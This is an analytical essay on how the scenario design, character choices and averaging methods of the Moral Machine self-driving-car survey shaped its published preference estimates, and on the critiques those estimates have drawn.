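# How scenario design shaped the findings of the Moral Machine experiment

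## What the Moral Machine asked and what it reported

The Moral Machine is an online survey about unavoidable crashes involving self-driving cars. In each question, a car's brakes have failed and the visitor chooses which of two groups of characters will die. Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the University of British Columbia and the Toulouse School of Economics launched the survey in June 2016 and reported the results in the journal *Nature* in 2018. Visitors from around the world tended to save people over pets, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. They also showed weaker tendencies to save women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people. Other researchers have since questioned how much these results reflect views the visitors already held and how much they reflect the form of the questions.

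*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the survey with this scenario. A self-driving car is heading for a pedestrian crossing when its brakes fail. If it stays on course, it will kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against a "do not cross" signal. If it swerves, it will kill the man, woman and boy inside it. Visitors saw a picture of each outcome, side by side, with the question "What should the self-driving car do?", and clicked on one. A button under each picture opened a written description of the characters and their fate. There was no third answer, so visitors who found both outcomes equally bad, or who wanted the car to ignore everyone's age, could only pick a picture anyway or leave.

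A visitor who chose to stay on course in this scenario might have been thinking of the boy, but might also have disapproved of jaywalking, believed that a car should give its passengers some priority, or been reluctant to make the car swerve at all. The team could not identify the motive from one click, so it needed a great many clicks on scenarios that combined the same features in different ways.

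### Why the team built it

Edmond Awad and Sohan Dsouza of the MIT Media Lab built the site. Iyad Rahwan, also at MIT, had planned the research with the psychologists Azim Shariff and Jean-François Bonnefon, and the three had already run surveys on the subject. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), participants approved of cars that sacrifice their passengers to save a greater number of pedestrians, even when they imagined themselves in the car with a relative or their own child. But they were less keen to buy such a car. They disapproved of regulations that would require this sacrifice, and said such regulations would make them less likely to buy a self-driving car.

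That finding gave the team a practical reason to study public opinion. On the project's page, *Moral Machine*, Rahwan presents the work as a way for manufacturers and regulators to learn what might undermine trust in driverless cars. Awad and colleagues go further and argue that citizens will stay away from the cars if they reject the principles in the software, which would make even perfect agreement among ethicists useless. They accept that nobody knows how often a car will face such a dilemma, because drivers who die in crashes cannot report one and survivors may never have noticed it. They argue that society has to settle the principles beforehand, however rare the dilemmas are.

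Earlier surveys had usually tested one preference at a time, or a simple combination of two or three. A dozen preferences combine into millions of possible scenarios, far too many for a conventional sample, and the Moral Machine team also wanted to compare countries. So they built what they call a "serious game", a survey entertaining enough for people to play unpaid and share.

### Thirteen scenarios and nine dimensions

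Each session had 13 scenarios. In each scenario, the visitor chose which of two groups to save, and the other group always died. The site drew each group's one to five characters from a set of 20 that included a baby in a stroller, a doctor, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

The survey measured nine contrasts, or dimensions. Six concerned who the characters were or how many there were: humans or pets, more characters or fewer, young or old, female or male, fit or less fit, high or low social status. Awad and colleagues explain that every session contained two scenarios on each of these six, plus one that the site assembled entirely at random. The other three dimensions varied at random in every scenario: which group would die if the car did nothing, whether both groups were on foot or one was in the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

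Age, gender, fitness and social status are personal features, meaning characteristics of a possible victim. Group size, the choice between swerving and staying on course, and the choice between passengers and pedestrians are structural features, meaning characteristics of the situation. The two remaining dimensions are harder to place. Crossing against the signal is a behavior rather than a personal characteristic, and the contrast between humans and pets does not compare people with each other. The distinction between personal and structural features matters because many people who would gladly accept a car programmed to save the larger group would object to one programmed to value some people's lives above others'.

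At the end of a session, the site showed visitors which character they had saved most often and which they had sacrificed most often. It also estimated how much each dimension had weighed in their choices and compared that with the average for everyone else. Visitors could share this summary on social networks, and the team had hoped the site would go viral. From October 2016, visitors could also fill in an optional survey about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion, and 492,921 of them completed it. None of the published results come from the site's three other modes, in which people could design their own scenarios, browse other people's, or try classic trolley problems about diverting a runaway tram from a larger group of people towards a smaller one.

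The site started in English, and the team added nine more languages between November 2016 and March 2017: Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. By the time of the *Nature* article, the site had gathered 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Awad and colleagues report 2.3 million respondents in the supplementary information, an average of about 17 decisions each, or a little more than one session.

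### How to read the numbers

The survey collected stated preferences, which researchers infer from answers to hypothetical questions rather than from real behaviour. Visitors to the site did not have to live with the results of their choices. This matters because, in the team's earlier work, the same participants expressed quite different preferences when asked what a car ought to do and when asked which car they would buy, even though both questions were hypothetical.

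The survey was also forced-choice, meaning each question offered two outcomes and no way to express indifference, abstain or ask for equal treatment. Everyone who answered a scenario about a young group and an old group therefore recorded a decision in favour of one of them, whatever they thought of the comparison.

The team used conjoint analysis to infer visitors' preferences from their individual clicks. This method varies several features at once and estimates from people's choices how much each one matters. Market researchers use it to study products and political scientists use it to study candidates, which people also judge on several features at once. For each feature, the analysis produces an average marginal component effect (AMCE), here called the average effect. This is how much the feature changes the probability that visitors spare a character, averaged over all the other features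 shown.

Visitors' probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than their probability of sparing old ones. Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, read this as a difference of 49 percentage points. It does not mean that visitors chose the young 49% of the time. When a scenario sets young against old, one group lives and the other dies, so the two probabilities add up to 1. A gap of 0.49 therefore corresponds to roughly 75 decisions out of 100 for the young and 25 for the old. The effect would be 0 if decisions were evenly split and 1 if everyone saved the young every time.

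Awad and colleagues chart the nine average effects as bars and state two of them in the text, 0.49 for age and 0.06 for staying on course. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024) quote the human values for most of the others to one decimal place in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, which compares them with the answers of 52 AI models. They give both 0.3 and 0.4 for crossing legally, and both 0.6 and 0.7 for group size. The group size figures may not be means, because an earlier comparison, Takemoto's *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023), used the human effect of four extra characters, which is larger than the mean. The mean effect of group size must lie between the effects for species and age, because it ranks between them in the *Nature* chart.

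| Dimension | What visitors favoured | Average effect (AMCE) |
|---|---|---|
| Species | Humans over pets | about 0.6 |
| Group size | More characters over fewer | between 0.49 and about 0.6 |
| Age | The young over the old | 0.49 |
| Law | Pedestrians crossing legally over jaywalkers | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Social status | Higher status over lower | about 0.3 |
| Fitness | The fit over the less fit | about 0.2 |
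| Gender | Women over men | about 0.1 |
| Relation to the car | Pedestrians over passengers | about 0.1 |
| Intervention | Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 |

The preferences in the lower rows are much weaker than the word "preference" suggests. An effect of 0.1 corresponds to a split of about 55 to 45, and the 0.06 for staying on course to one of 53 to 47. The same average can also arise in different ways. Awad and colleagues note that visitors were free to follow a simple rule, such as always letting the car go straight on. A visitor who did so would have a personal effect of 1 for staying on course and an expected effect of 0 for age, gender and everything else, because chance decided who stood in the car's path. If 6 visitors in 100 followed that rule and the other 94 gave no weight to whether the car swerved, the average effect would be 0.06. It would also be 0.06 if all 100 leaned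 very slightly towards staying on course.

All of these figures have little random error. With a sample of 35.2 million, the standard error for age is 0.0008, and the bars in the chart have no visible margins of error. But collecting more answers to the same question cannot show how many people would have chosen an option it didn't offer.

The team also compared how often visitors spared each character on its own with how often they spared an ordinary adult. A lone girl's probability of being spared was 0.15 higher than that of an adult man or woman. Visitors spared the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman most often. They spared the cat least often and the criminal second least often, below the dog.

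### What the team concluded

Awad and colleagues single out the three strongest preferences, which were for sparing humans, more lives and young lives. They write that these may be essential "building blocks for machine ethics", or at least topics that policymakers have to consider. They found that no demographic group among the respondents reversed any of the nine preferences. Men and women both favoured female characters, for example, though women did so more strongly. Countries differed more, and the team sorted them into three broad clusters by how much weight respondents gave each dimension.

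Awad and colleagues compared their results with the rules that Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published in 2017. They describe these rules as the only attempt until then to give official guidance on the ethical choices of self-driving cars. Rule 7 puts the protection of human life above that of animals, which matches the survey results. Rule 9 leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many, and the team thought it would be useful for regulators to know that the public would strongly support such programming. But Rule 9 also prohibits any distinction based on personal features, such as age. This contradicts the third building block, the preference for sparing the young, and would also exclude the weaker preferences for sparing women, the fit and people of high status.

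Awad and colleagues did not recommend that Germany change its rule. They write that policymakers need not follow public opinion by letting cars favour children, women, athletes or executives. In the supplementary information, they add that they do not endorse valuing any human above others or suggest that self-driving cars should discriminate on any of the survey's categories. They also warn against treating the data as definitive evidence of what societies want, because respondents chose to take part and were not guaranteed to represent their countries.

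Their advice to regulators nevertheless relies on the size of the age effect. They argue that a government that gives children no special status will have to explain its reasons, and will face a strong backlash when a self-driving car sacrifices children. The survey did not ask anyone how they would react to such a crash, or whether they would accept a rule that treats everyone alike. The prediction assumes that people who spared the young in a forced choice want cars to favor the young, and would be angry if cars did not.

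Bigman and Gray (2020) challenged that step in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, published in the same journal. They argue that the apparent wish to treat people unequally comes from the survey's trolley-type format and does not hold up under a revised one. A preference that people really hold should reappear when the question is asked differently. If they are right about age, the same doubt extends to gender, fitness and status, and perhaps to some of the structural features. It is then unclear which of the nine numbers reflect people's preferences and which reflect the design of the questionnaire.

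## How the dimensions and characters were chosen

Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon thought of the project one day in November 2015. A *New Yorker* article, *A Study on Driverless-Car Ethics Offers a Troubling Look Into Our Values*, quotes three phrases from the notes Rahwan took that day: "# of people on the road", "# of people in the car" and "odds of dying". All three describe the situation rather than the victims. By the time the site opened the following June, the team had made death certain in every scene and added the age, gender, fitness and social status of the people involved.

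Awad explains these additions in his 2017 master's thesis, *Moral Machine*. He lists factors that might matter in a crash, starting with whether a person is inside the car, whether the car acts or does nothing, and whether pedestrians obey the signal. He then asks whether personal features also matter, to the extent that a car could detect them and people think they affect someone's chance of survival or value to society. But chance of survival cannot justify any choice in the finished survey, because an athlete in the group not spared is as certain to die as anyone else. A visitor who took the scenes literally and favoured athletes must have had some other reason.

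The designers also needed to attract many participants. Awad and Dsouza, in *Inside the Moral Machine*, recall spending a month on several design concepts before settling on a survey modelled on personality quizzes and designed to encourage sharing. According to Awad's thesis, the site had to be short and visually engaging, and to give visitors a "personality mirror". These requirements probably favoured vivid characters, since people are more likely to share a quiz result about a girl or a criminal than one about their attitude to swerving. In a later interview, *Engaging people in this discussion will increase trust*, Awad says that trying to make the site popular forced some decisions that were "not ideal for a scientific experiment", such as keeping text to a minimum.

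### How the generator built a scenario

The supplementary information to the *Nature* article lists the 20 characters. Twelve are male and female versions of six types: an ordinary adult, an elderly person, a "large" person, an athlete, an executive and a doctor. The others are a boy, a girl, a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

For 12 of the 13 scenarios in a session, the program started from one of six character dimensions. For a gender scenario, it had seven pairs of female and male counterparts, such as a girl and a boy or a female and a male athlete. It chose a number from one to five, drew that many pairs, with repeats allowed, and put the female characters on one side and the male characters on the other. Two pairs might give a girl and a female doctor against a boy and a male doctor. The groups therefore matched in age, fitness and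 occupation and differed only in gender.

Seven pairs allow 7 different scenarios with one character on each side, 28 with two, 84 with three, 210 with four and 462 with five, which makes 791. The program then laid the three structural features over the characters:

- Either group could be the one that died if the car stayed on course (2 possibilities).
- The female group could be in the car and the male group on the crossing, or the other way round, or both groups could be on foot (3 possibilities).
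- There could be no crossing signal, or a signal that made one group's crossing legal or illegal, which also settled the other group's position (3 possibilities).

Multiplying these gives 18 structural variants, so the 791 gender scenarios became 14,238.

Age and fitness scenarios followed the same method with three levels instead of two. For age, the levels were children, ordinary adults and elderly people, and the program always paired characters of the same gender. A man counted as the younger character beside an elderly man and as the older one beside a boy. The average effect of 0.49 for age therefore combines three contrasts, and two of the six pairs contain no child. This weakens the link between that number and the warning by Awad and colleagues about a backlash when a car sacrifices children, although other results from the survey show that visitors were especially keen to save children.

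In the scenarios about group size, the program put the same one to four characters on both sides and then added at least one more, possibly a cat, to one side, up to a total of five. Awad's thesis uses the economics term "Pareto dominates" for the larger group's relation to the smaller one, meaning that it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Visitors never had to choose between one child and three elderly men in these scenarios, so the strong preference for larger groups comes from scenes in which numbers and personal features did not conflict.

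| Character dimension | Who faced whom | Distinct scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | A group against the same group with extra characters | 1,168,629 |
| Species | Pets against an equal number of humans | 193,038 |
| Social value | A lower tier of characters against a higher tier | 58,547 |
| Gender | Female characters against their male counterparts | 791 |
| Age | Younger characters against older ones | 461 |
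| Fitness | Fitter characters against less fit ones | 461 |

These add up to 1,421,927 scenarios, or 25,594,686 with the structural variants.

### Eight decisions out of thirteen

Visitors saw less variety than the total of nearly 26 million possible scenarios suggests. Group size accounts for 82% of that total, while age, gender, fitness and social value together account for about 4%. If the program had drawn each session's 12 scenarios evenly from the whole pool, about ten would typically have been on group size, and a scenario on any of those four personal features would have come up only about once every two sessions.

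The Moral Machine's program generated two scenarios for each of the six character dimensions. Four of these dimensions concern personal features, so 8 of the 13 decisions compared people by age, gender, fitness or social value. Two more compared humans with pets, and two compared a larger group with a smaller one. No scenario was devoted solely to the structural features, because the site hardly ever showed two groups of the same type.

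The quota had a good statistical reason. The team wanted to compare all the dimensions with each other, and without the quota visitors would have given very few answers about gender or age. But it also meant that the team's list of dimensions, rather than anything known about crashes, determined how many questions were about the worth of different people. Some visitors had quite different concerns. Awad and Dsouza quote rules that people proposed on Reddit, such as that the car should never change its track, that it should minimise harm, and that passengers should take on the risk. None of these rules mentions who the victims are, though a few comments are not a sample.

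The philosopher Abby Everett Jaques argues in *Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019) that the questions encouraged bias. She claims that people who have to choose between two schematic outcomes will base their choice on whatever distinguishes the two. The site made fitness or homelessness the visible difference and gave visitors little else to reason with, which she thinks implied that the feature was morally relevant. On this view, visitors had biases of their own, but the survey encouraged them to act on those biases.

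This cannot be the whole explanation, because the effects differ so much in size. Age and gender scenarios had the same format, the same kind of matched pairs and the same quota, yet the average effect was 0.49 for age and only about 0.1 for gender. If visitors had simply based their choice on whatever differed, they would have had no reason to agree so much more about age. Jaques's argument is stronger against the small effects. Someone who would be happy for a car to ignore gender, but who needs some basis for choosing, may well save the women, and only a few such visitors in every hundred are needed to move a 50–50 split to 55–45.

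A scenario's position in the session had little effect on the results, which suggests that the early scenarios did not teach visitors to look for personal features in the later ones. The site varied the order of the 13 scenarios between sessions and switched the left and right pictures at random. Awad and colleagues estimated the effects separately for each position, from first to thirteenth. The estimates were very similar, and where they differed, they pointed in the same direction. The effects also kept their direction and ranking when the team used only each visitor's first completed session, before the site had shown that person a summary. The philosophers Furey and Hill (2020), in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, point out that the order of presentation changes how people judge trolley cases, but they are wrong to complain that the project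 does not control for it.

So the preferences were already present in the first scenario and did not build up over the session. However, the check compares scenarios only by their position in the session, so it would not reveal whether visitors judged a homeless person differently just after a scene with a child.

### How labels became pictures

Because visitors chose between pictures, every dimension had to be recognisable at a glance. The *New Yorker* article describes an elderly person stooping over a cane, an athlete jogging in shorts and a sweatband, a "large" person with a big stomach, an executive walking briskly with a briefcase, and a hunched homeless person with a hat, a beard and patched clothes.

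For fitness, the generator used athletes as the top level, ordinary adults as the middle and large people as the bottom. The chart in *Nature* sets "sparing the fit" against "sparing the large", although a large person is not necessarily unfit. A visitor who saved the athlete might have assumed that the athlete was healthier, admired people who exercise, or disliked fat people. The average effect combines choices made for any of these reasons.

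Status was harder to depict, and the team changed its definition between the survey and the article. The generator's "social value" dimension put homeless people and criminals in the lowest of three tiers, ordinary men and women in the middle, and pregnant women, executives and doctors in the highest. The program paired characters from different tiers and put the lower-ranking ones on one side and the higher-ranking ones on the other. Awad and colleagues explain in a note that "social value" refers to how these characters are widely perceived.

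Even as a guess about perceptions, this puts very different things on one scale. A visitor might save a doctor for being useful and an executive for being successful, and might save a pregnant woman because two lives seem to be at stake, which is closer to a preference for saving more people. The criminal is the only one of these characters whose label refers to past conduct. Jaques objects that the categories do not indicate the value of actual people. It is not obvious why an executive should count for more than a teacher, many homeless people are war veterans, and "criminal" covers both someone convicted of using marijuana and a mass murderer. Jaques adds that nobody could calculate a person's real value to society, because it depends on an endless chain of consequences. For example, a kind doctor may save the life of a future dictator.

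Jaques also describes the site as ranking doctors above businesspeople, but the generator put both in the top tier and never set them against each other in a social value scenario. The objections do not depend on that detail.

The *Nature* article calls the social value dimension "social status". In it, Awad and colleagues write that criminals, pregnant women and doctors were not linked to any of the nine factors and "mostly served to make scenarios less repetitive". This is hard to reconcile with the supplementary information. The generator used these characters to build social value scenarios, millions of visitors answered them, and the team left them out when it calculated the effect.

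The supplementary information is also inconsistent about which scenarios remained. One passage states that the analysis compares only homeless people with executives. Another states that the team excluded every scenario with a doctor, a pregnant woman or a criminal, which would leave ordinary men and women in. Of the 24 pairs the generator could draw for this dimension, 2 remain under the first description and 8 under the second. The narrower definition made the result easier to interpret, and Awad and colleagues report a similar effect size when the excluded scenarios are included.

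The status scenarios also partly mixed status with gender. The program matched the gender of each pair for age and fitness, but not for social value. The homeless person had only one icon, with a beard, while executives came in male and female versions. A choice between a homeless person and a female executive was therefore also a choice between an apparent man and a woman. Since visitors favoured women by only about 0.1, this could explain only a small part of the status effect of about 0.3. A more serious doubt comes from *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, in which Awad, Dsouza and colleagues report that status was the only dimension on which visitors' direct statements clearly differed from their choices.

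Some icons were ambiguous. Furey and Hill mention a figure with a medical symbol, which could be taken for a doctor or a patient. When one of them asked relatives to try the survey, the relatives interpreted the figure differently and made different decisions as a result.

The written description would have settled the question for anyone who opened it. Awad and colleagues compared answers given with and without the description and found larger effects among visitors who had seen it. They conclude that unclear pictures may have made the published effects too small, but not too large. That is plausible, although people who open a description may also be more deliberate in other ways, and words in the description, such as "criminal", may have influenced their answers. The doctor icon could have had little effect on the nine main results, because doctors did not contribute to the published status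 effect and a doctor always faced another doctor in the gender scenarios. The confusion matters more for the place of doctors in the ranking of individual characters.

### How individual characters fared

That ranking comes from the one fully random scenario in each session, in which the program could put any one to five characters on each side without matching them. The team used only the scenes in which one side had a single character. In these scenes, the girl had an advantage of 0.15 over an ordinary adult, and the cat had a penalty of 0.16.

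In the ranking of how likely visitors were to spare a lone character of each type, doctors came just behind the baby, the children and the pregnant woman. Athletes and executives followed, then the large woman, the large man and the homeless person. The elderly man and the elderly woman ranked below the homeless person and just above the dog. The preference for women held for the athlete, the executive and the large person, but the male doctor and the elderly man ranked above their female counterparts.

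The penalty of 0.16 for a cat is much smaller than the average effect of about 0.6 for humans over pets because the two figures come from different kinds of scenario. In a species scenario, pets faced an equal number of humans. In a random scenario, a lone character often faced a larger group, and visitors tended to save the larger group whoever the lone character was. A lone man must therefore have had a fairly low chance of survival, which limited how much replacing him with a cat could reduce it. For the same reason, the criminal's place below the dog shows only that criminals did slightly worse than dogs against the same broad mixture of opponents, not that most visitors would save a dog over one criminal.

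Visitors spared the baby in the stroller more than any other character, but it never appeared in the age scenarios. Its high ranking therefore did not contribute to the 0.49 estimate for age, and is separate evidence that visitors wanted to protect the very young.

### What the survey left out

The characters had no specified race, religion or disability, and none were related to the visitor. Visitors also could not learn who had caused the danger, except that some pedestrians were crossing against the signal.

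Under the team's quota, another character dimension would have meant two more scenarios per session or fewer for the existing dimensions, and it would have required new pictures. In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) also defend simplicity on scientific grounds. They argue that realistic crashes involve so many factors at once that the answers would apply only to those particular crashes, whereas simple scenes can isolate general principles. These reasons explain why the list of features was short, but not why it included executives and left out relatives.

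Awad and colleagues say they left out relatives because their earlier work had found no strong effect of family relationships on moral preferences. Furey and Hill think such relationships matter a great deal. They describe a runaway trolley that will kill five strangers unless you pull a lever to divert it, which would kill your four children. They write that most people agree you may leave the lever alone, and they take this to show that we have stronger obligations to our families than to strangers.

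Furey and Hill do not report a survey of their own, but their judgement is hard to dispute, and it is compatible with the team's finding. In the earlier study, participants said which car they approved of while imagining a relative beside them, whereas Furey and Hill ask whether a parent is allowed not to kill. A person can think that cars in general should save the greater number and still forgive a parent who does not. Even so, the team had some reason to put visitors' families in the car, because the survey was about public acceptance.

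Furey and Hill's other example concerns responsibility. A self-driving car cannot stop. If it stays on course, it will hit a vehicle whose passenger is not wearing a seat belt, and if it swerves, it will hit a vehicle whose passenger is belted. The belted passenger is more likely to survive, so a car that minimises deaths should swerve. Furey and Hill find this immoral, because it puts someone in danger for having been careful.

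The Moral Machine could not have included this case. The case depends on different odds of survival, but the survey presented deaths as certain. It also needs people in two different vehicles. Awad and colleagues ruled out choices between two groups of passengers because they would require a second self-driving car, a complication they left for future work.

Just 2 of the 13 scenarios were built to set a larger group against a smaller one, so Furey and Hill go too far when they claim that the project presents only cases that encourage people to maximise the number of lives saved. The crossing signal also tested whether visitors would hold reckless behaviour against someone, and they did, although jaywalking is a narrow measure of responsibility.

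More broadly, they argue that this selection misleads the public into believing that a moral car is one they would not want to buy, and that the resulting delay in adopting self-driving cars will lead to deaths. The team's 2015 surveys, conducted before the Moral Machine existed, had already shown a conflict between approving of a car and wanting to buy it. Awad and colleagues also tested whether exposure to these dilemmas puts people off self-driving cars, and found no evidence that it does.

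The *Nature* article does not explain why the team left out race, religion and disability. One plausible reason is that a viral quiz asking millions of people to choose between races would have been offensive and possibly harmful. But the criteria in Awad's thesis do not lead to the list the team used. If a feature qualifies because people think it affects survival or value to society, disability qualifies at least as well as fitness. And if a car has to be able to detect the feature, an executive's job is a strange choice.

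Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, argue that omitting race was itself an ethical choice. The paper examines attempts to give machines values by studying what people prefer, and it starts from the principle that facts about preferences cannot by themselves establish what is right. They give the example of a culture that values members of an ethnic minority less. Cars that took their priorities from that culture would inherit the prejudice. The designers might answer that their scenarios never mentioned race, but Kim and colleagues reply that leaving it out was already a moral judgement about which preferences to collect. In their view, the result is poor anthropology, because it leaves out a widespread bias, and is ethically unsound, because nobody has evaluated the preferences that remain.

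The first half of this criticism is true but fairly mild. Awad and colleagues did not claim to have catalogued every prejudice, and their estimates for age or group size can be accurate without one for race. They would presumably answer the second half by saying that evaluation is a job for policymakers. That is reasonable if the survey only supplies information, but the team also proposed the three strongest preferences as possible building blocks for machine ethics. Race, which Bigman and Gray later used in a thought experiment of their own, shows why a preference's strength is not enough to justify including it. If the survey had included race and found a strong preference for one group, the team would surely not have proposed that preference as a building block.

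## How pairing rules and averaging produced the effect sizes

The published effects also depend on which groups the program paired against each other and how the team averaged the answers. With a different mix of pairs, the same visitors' opinions would have produced an age effect of about 0.245 instead of 0.49, and the preference for the young would have dropped out of the top three.

The team took its method from political science. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, introduced the average effect (AMCE) and showed that researchers who assign features at random can estimate it without assuming any particular model of how people decide. For age, the formula is:

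AMCE = Σₛ p(s) × [E(Y | young, s) − E(Y | old, s)]

- Y is 1 if the visitor spared a group and 0 if the group died.
- s stands for one combination of everything else in the scene: the group's other features and all the features of the group opposite.
- E(Y | young, s) is the average of Y for young groups in that setting, which is simply the proportion that visitors spared. E(Y | old, s) is the same proportion for old groups.
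- p(s) is the weight given to that setting. The weights add up to 1.
- Σₛ means that the results for all the settings are added together.

For each setting, the calculation subtracts how often visitors spared an old group from how often they spared a young group, then averages these differences over all settings. To do this, Awad and colleagues entered every scene twice, once for each group, and ran a linear regression, which gives the same answer as subtracting the proportions directly.

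The result is a causal effect only under three assumptions. One is that there is no carry-over, meaning that a visitor's choice in a scene doesn't depend on the other scenes in the session. The estimates were similar for all 13 positions in the session, which supports this. Another is that choices don't depend on which picture is on the left. The team estimated the effects separately for left and right pictures and found only small differences. The team also compared phones with desktop computers, because phones showed one picture at a time, with smaller characters. Some effects differed, but not by much and never in direction.

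The remaining assumption is random assignment, which means that chance decides which features a group has and that every combination the analysis covers can occur. As a check, the team calculated the effects once with the planned proportions of scenes and once with the proportions visitors saw, and got very similar results.

These checks are good evidence that the features in the pictures influenced visitors' choices. They don't show that visitors held views about those features beforehand, because someone who used age only to break ties would also satisfy all three assumptions.

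### Adding pairs of the same type

In the main analysis, young groups always faced old ones. If visitors spared the young in a proportion q of these scenes, the effect d is:

d = q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, so q = (1 + d) / 2

For age, q is (1 + 0.49) / 2, or 74.5%.

Strictly, this differs from the quantity in the formula, which compares young and old groups facing the same opposing group. The survey never allowed that comparison, because it always paired a young group with an old one. A standard conjoint experiment draws the two sides independently, so two young groups or two old groups sometimes face each other.

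Awad and colleagues had good reasons for some of their pairing rules. A car cannot stay on course in both outcomes, and a group can only be larger in comparison with a smaller one. They also defend the pairing rule for age, fitness and social value, arguing that "young" can be taken to mean "younger". But they concede that the rule was not justified for gender and species, since a scenario could easily have men on both sides.

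They had recently added a small proportion of scenes with similar groups on both sides, for every character dimension except group size, but left these out of the main results. If they had included them and given them equal weight, they would have expected the other five character effects to halve, the three structural effects to rise and the effect of group size to stay the same. (They count crossing legally as structural here, because it varied in every kind of scenario.)

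The halving follows from arithmetic. In a hypothetical set of 400 scenes, 200 set young against old, 100 set young against young, and 100 set old against old.

- In the 200 mixed scenes, visitors spare the young 149 times and the old 51 times.
- In the 100 scenes with two young groups, one group lives and one dies whatever the visitor thinks about age. So 100 of these 200 young groups survive.
- In the same way, 100 of the 200 old groups survive in the scenes that have only old people.

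In total, 249 of the 400 young groups (62.25%) and 151 of the 400 old groups (37.75%) survive. The difference is 0.245, half of 0.49, even though no one's preferences have changed.

Ganter (2021), in *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments*, proves that if a feature has k equally common types and the program pairs them at random, the effect is 1 − 1/k times the effect in unlike pairs alone. This factor is one half for two types and two thirds for three. The maximum effect shrinks by the same factor, so with two age groups, even visitors who saved the young at every opportunity would produce an effect of only 0.5.

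The structural effects would rise for a different reason. When both groups are the same type, visitors have little to go on except whether the car swerves, who is inside it and what the signals say. There is some evidence of this in the survey's own data. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, analysed 15.2 million Moral Machine decisions about scenes with pedestrians on both sides, and their tables make it possible to work out the effect of staying on course in particular scenes without signals:

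- **A man against a dog.** Visitors saved the man in 79% of decisions when the car was heading for him and in 83% when it was heading for the dog. They therefore let the car stay on course 21% and 83% of the time, an average of 52%, which gives an effect of 0.04.
- **An elderly man against a boy.** Visitors saved the boy in 83% of decisions when he was in the car's path and 93% when he was not. The effect of staying on course is 0.10.
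- **A man against a woman.** Visitors saved the man in only 19% of decisions when he was in the car's path, and the woman in 51% when she was. They let the car stay on course 65% of the time on average, an effect of 0.30.

The published effect for staying on course is 0.06. It is small partly because the program nearly always gave visitors a more striking difference on which to base their decision. If they had been choosing between two similar people, the effect might have been five times as large or more.

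The table below applies the team's predictions to the published figures. Awad and colleagues do not say how far the structural effects would rise, so the table gives only a lower limit for them.

| Dimension | Unlike pairs only (published) | Like and unlike pairs, equally weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | 0.49 to about 0.6 | unchanged |
| Law | 0.3 to 0.4 | above 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Species | about 0.6 | about 0.3 |
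| Age | 0.49 | 0.245 |
| Social status | about 0.3 | about 0.15 |
| Relation to the car | about 0.1 | above 0.1 |
| Fitness | about 0.2 | about 0.1 |
| Intervention | 0.06 | above 0.06 |
| Gender | about 0.1 | about 0.05 |

Group size would replace species at the top, and crossing legally would overtake age even if its own effect did not rise. Awad and colleagues proposed the three strongest preferences as possible building blocks for machine ethics. The top three would then be preferences for larger groups, humans and people who obey the signal. Gender would probably fall from seventh place to last.

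Awad and colleagues reasonably say that including the new scenes would make the comparison between the nine dimensions unfair. The published figures are all margins between opposites, and halving five of them while leaving group size unchanged would put the dimensions on different scales. Ganter also recommends building measures of preference from direct comparisons between unlike types, which is close to what the team did. So 0.49 is a legitimate figure, but it should be halved before being compared with an AMCE from an experiment with random pairing.

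The published ranking also compares effects measured under somewhat unequal conditions. Characters in a gender scenario matched in every other way, so only the structural features could also influence the choice. The effect of staying on course was measured in scenarios that also varied each of the six character dimensions in turn, including humans against pets.

### Direction without strength

A forced choice records which group a visitor picked, but not how much the visitor cared. If 100 people would each pay one cent to have the car spare the young rather than the old, and nothing to change any other feature of the scene, they would all pick the young group every time, and the age effect would be 1. The effect would also be 1 if all 100 were outraged by a car that killed the young, because they would make the same choices. If 75 people felt this outrage on behalf of the young and 25 felt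 it on behalf of the old, the effect would be only 0.5, even though everyone cared far more than the people who would pay one cent.

Conjoint analysis captures the relative strength of people's concerns because each scene varies several features at once. Visitors who care more about crossing signals than about age will sometimes sacrifice a child who is jaywalking, which lowers the age effect. But if all of a person's concerns became a hundred times weaker, their order of importance would stay the same and the person would make the same choices.

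Real people are probably less consistent when they care little, and inconsistency pulls an effect towards 0. With an average of 0.49, most visitors were probably not clicking at random in the age scenarios. But the average does not show whether their preference was mild or passionate, and Awad and colleagues' prediction of a strong backlash against cars that sacrifice children depends on which it was.

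### Weighting the crossing signals

For a given group, the program showed scenes without a crossing signal more often than it showed either legal crossings or illegal ones. Of the scenes with one boy and one elderly man that Agrawal and colleagues counted, 48% had no signal, 26% had the boy crossing legally, and 26% had him crossing illegally.

This matters if a feature has more influence in some of these conditions than in others, as gender did. For one man against one woman, the figures from Agrawal and colleagues give an effect in favour of the woman of 0.32 without a signal and 0.11 with one. Averaging over the scenes in the proportions above would give 0.21, while weighting the three conditions equally would give 0.18.

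Awad and colleagues weighted the three conditions equally by multiplying each observation by the inverse of its condition's probability. If the program showed one condition twice as often as another, each of its scenes counted half as much. They explain, correctly, that the original proportions did not reflect reality and could not be defended, but equal thirds do not describe real roads either.

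The weighting also had to correct a less obvious imbalance. In the scenes with a boy, an elderly man and a signal, the jaywalker was in the car's path 61% of the time. Without a correction, some of the visitors' disapproval of jaywalking would have looked like a preference for staying on course. The team says it weighted each "subgroup" of scenes by its planned probability, which should remove this distortion if the team took the car's direction into account when defining the subgroups.

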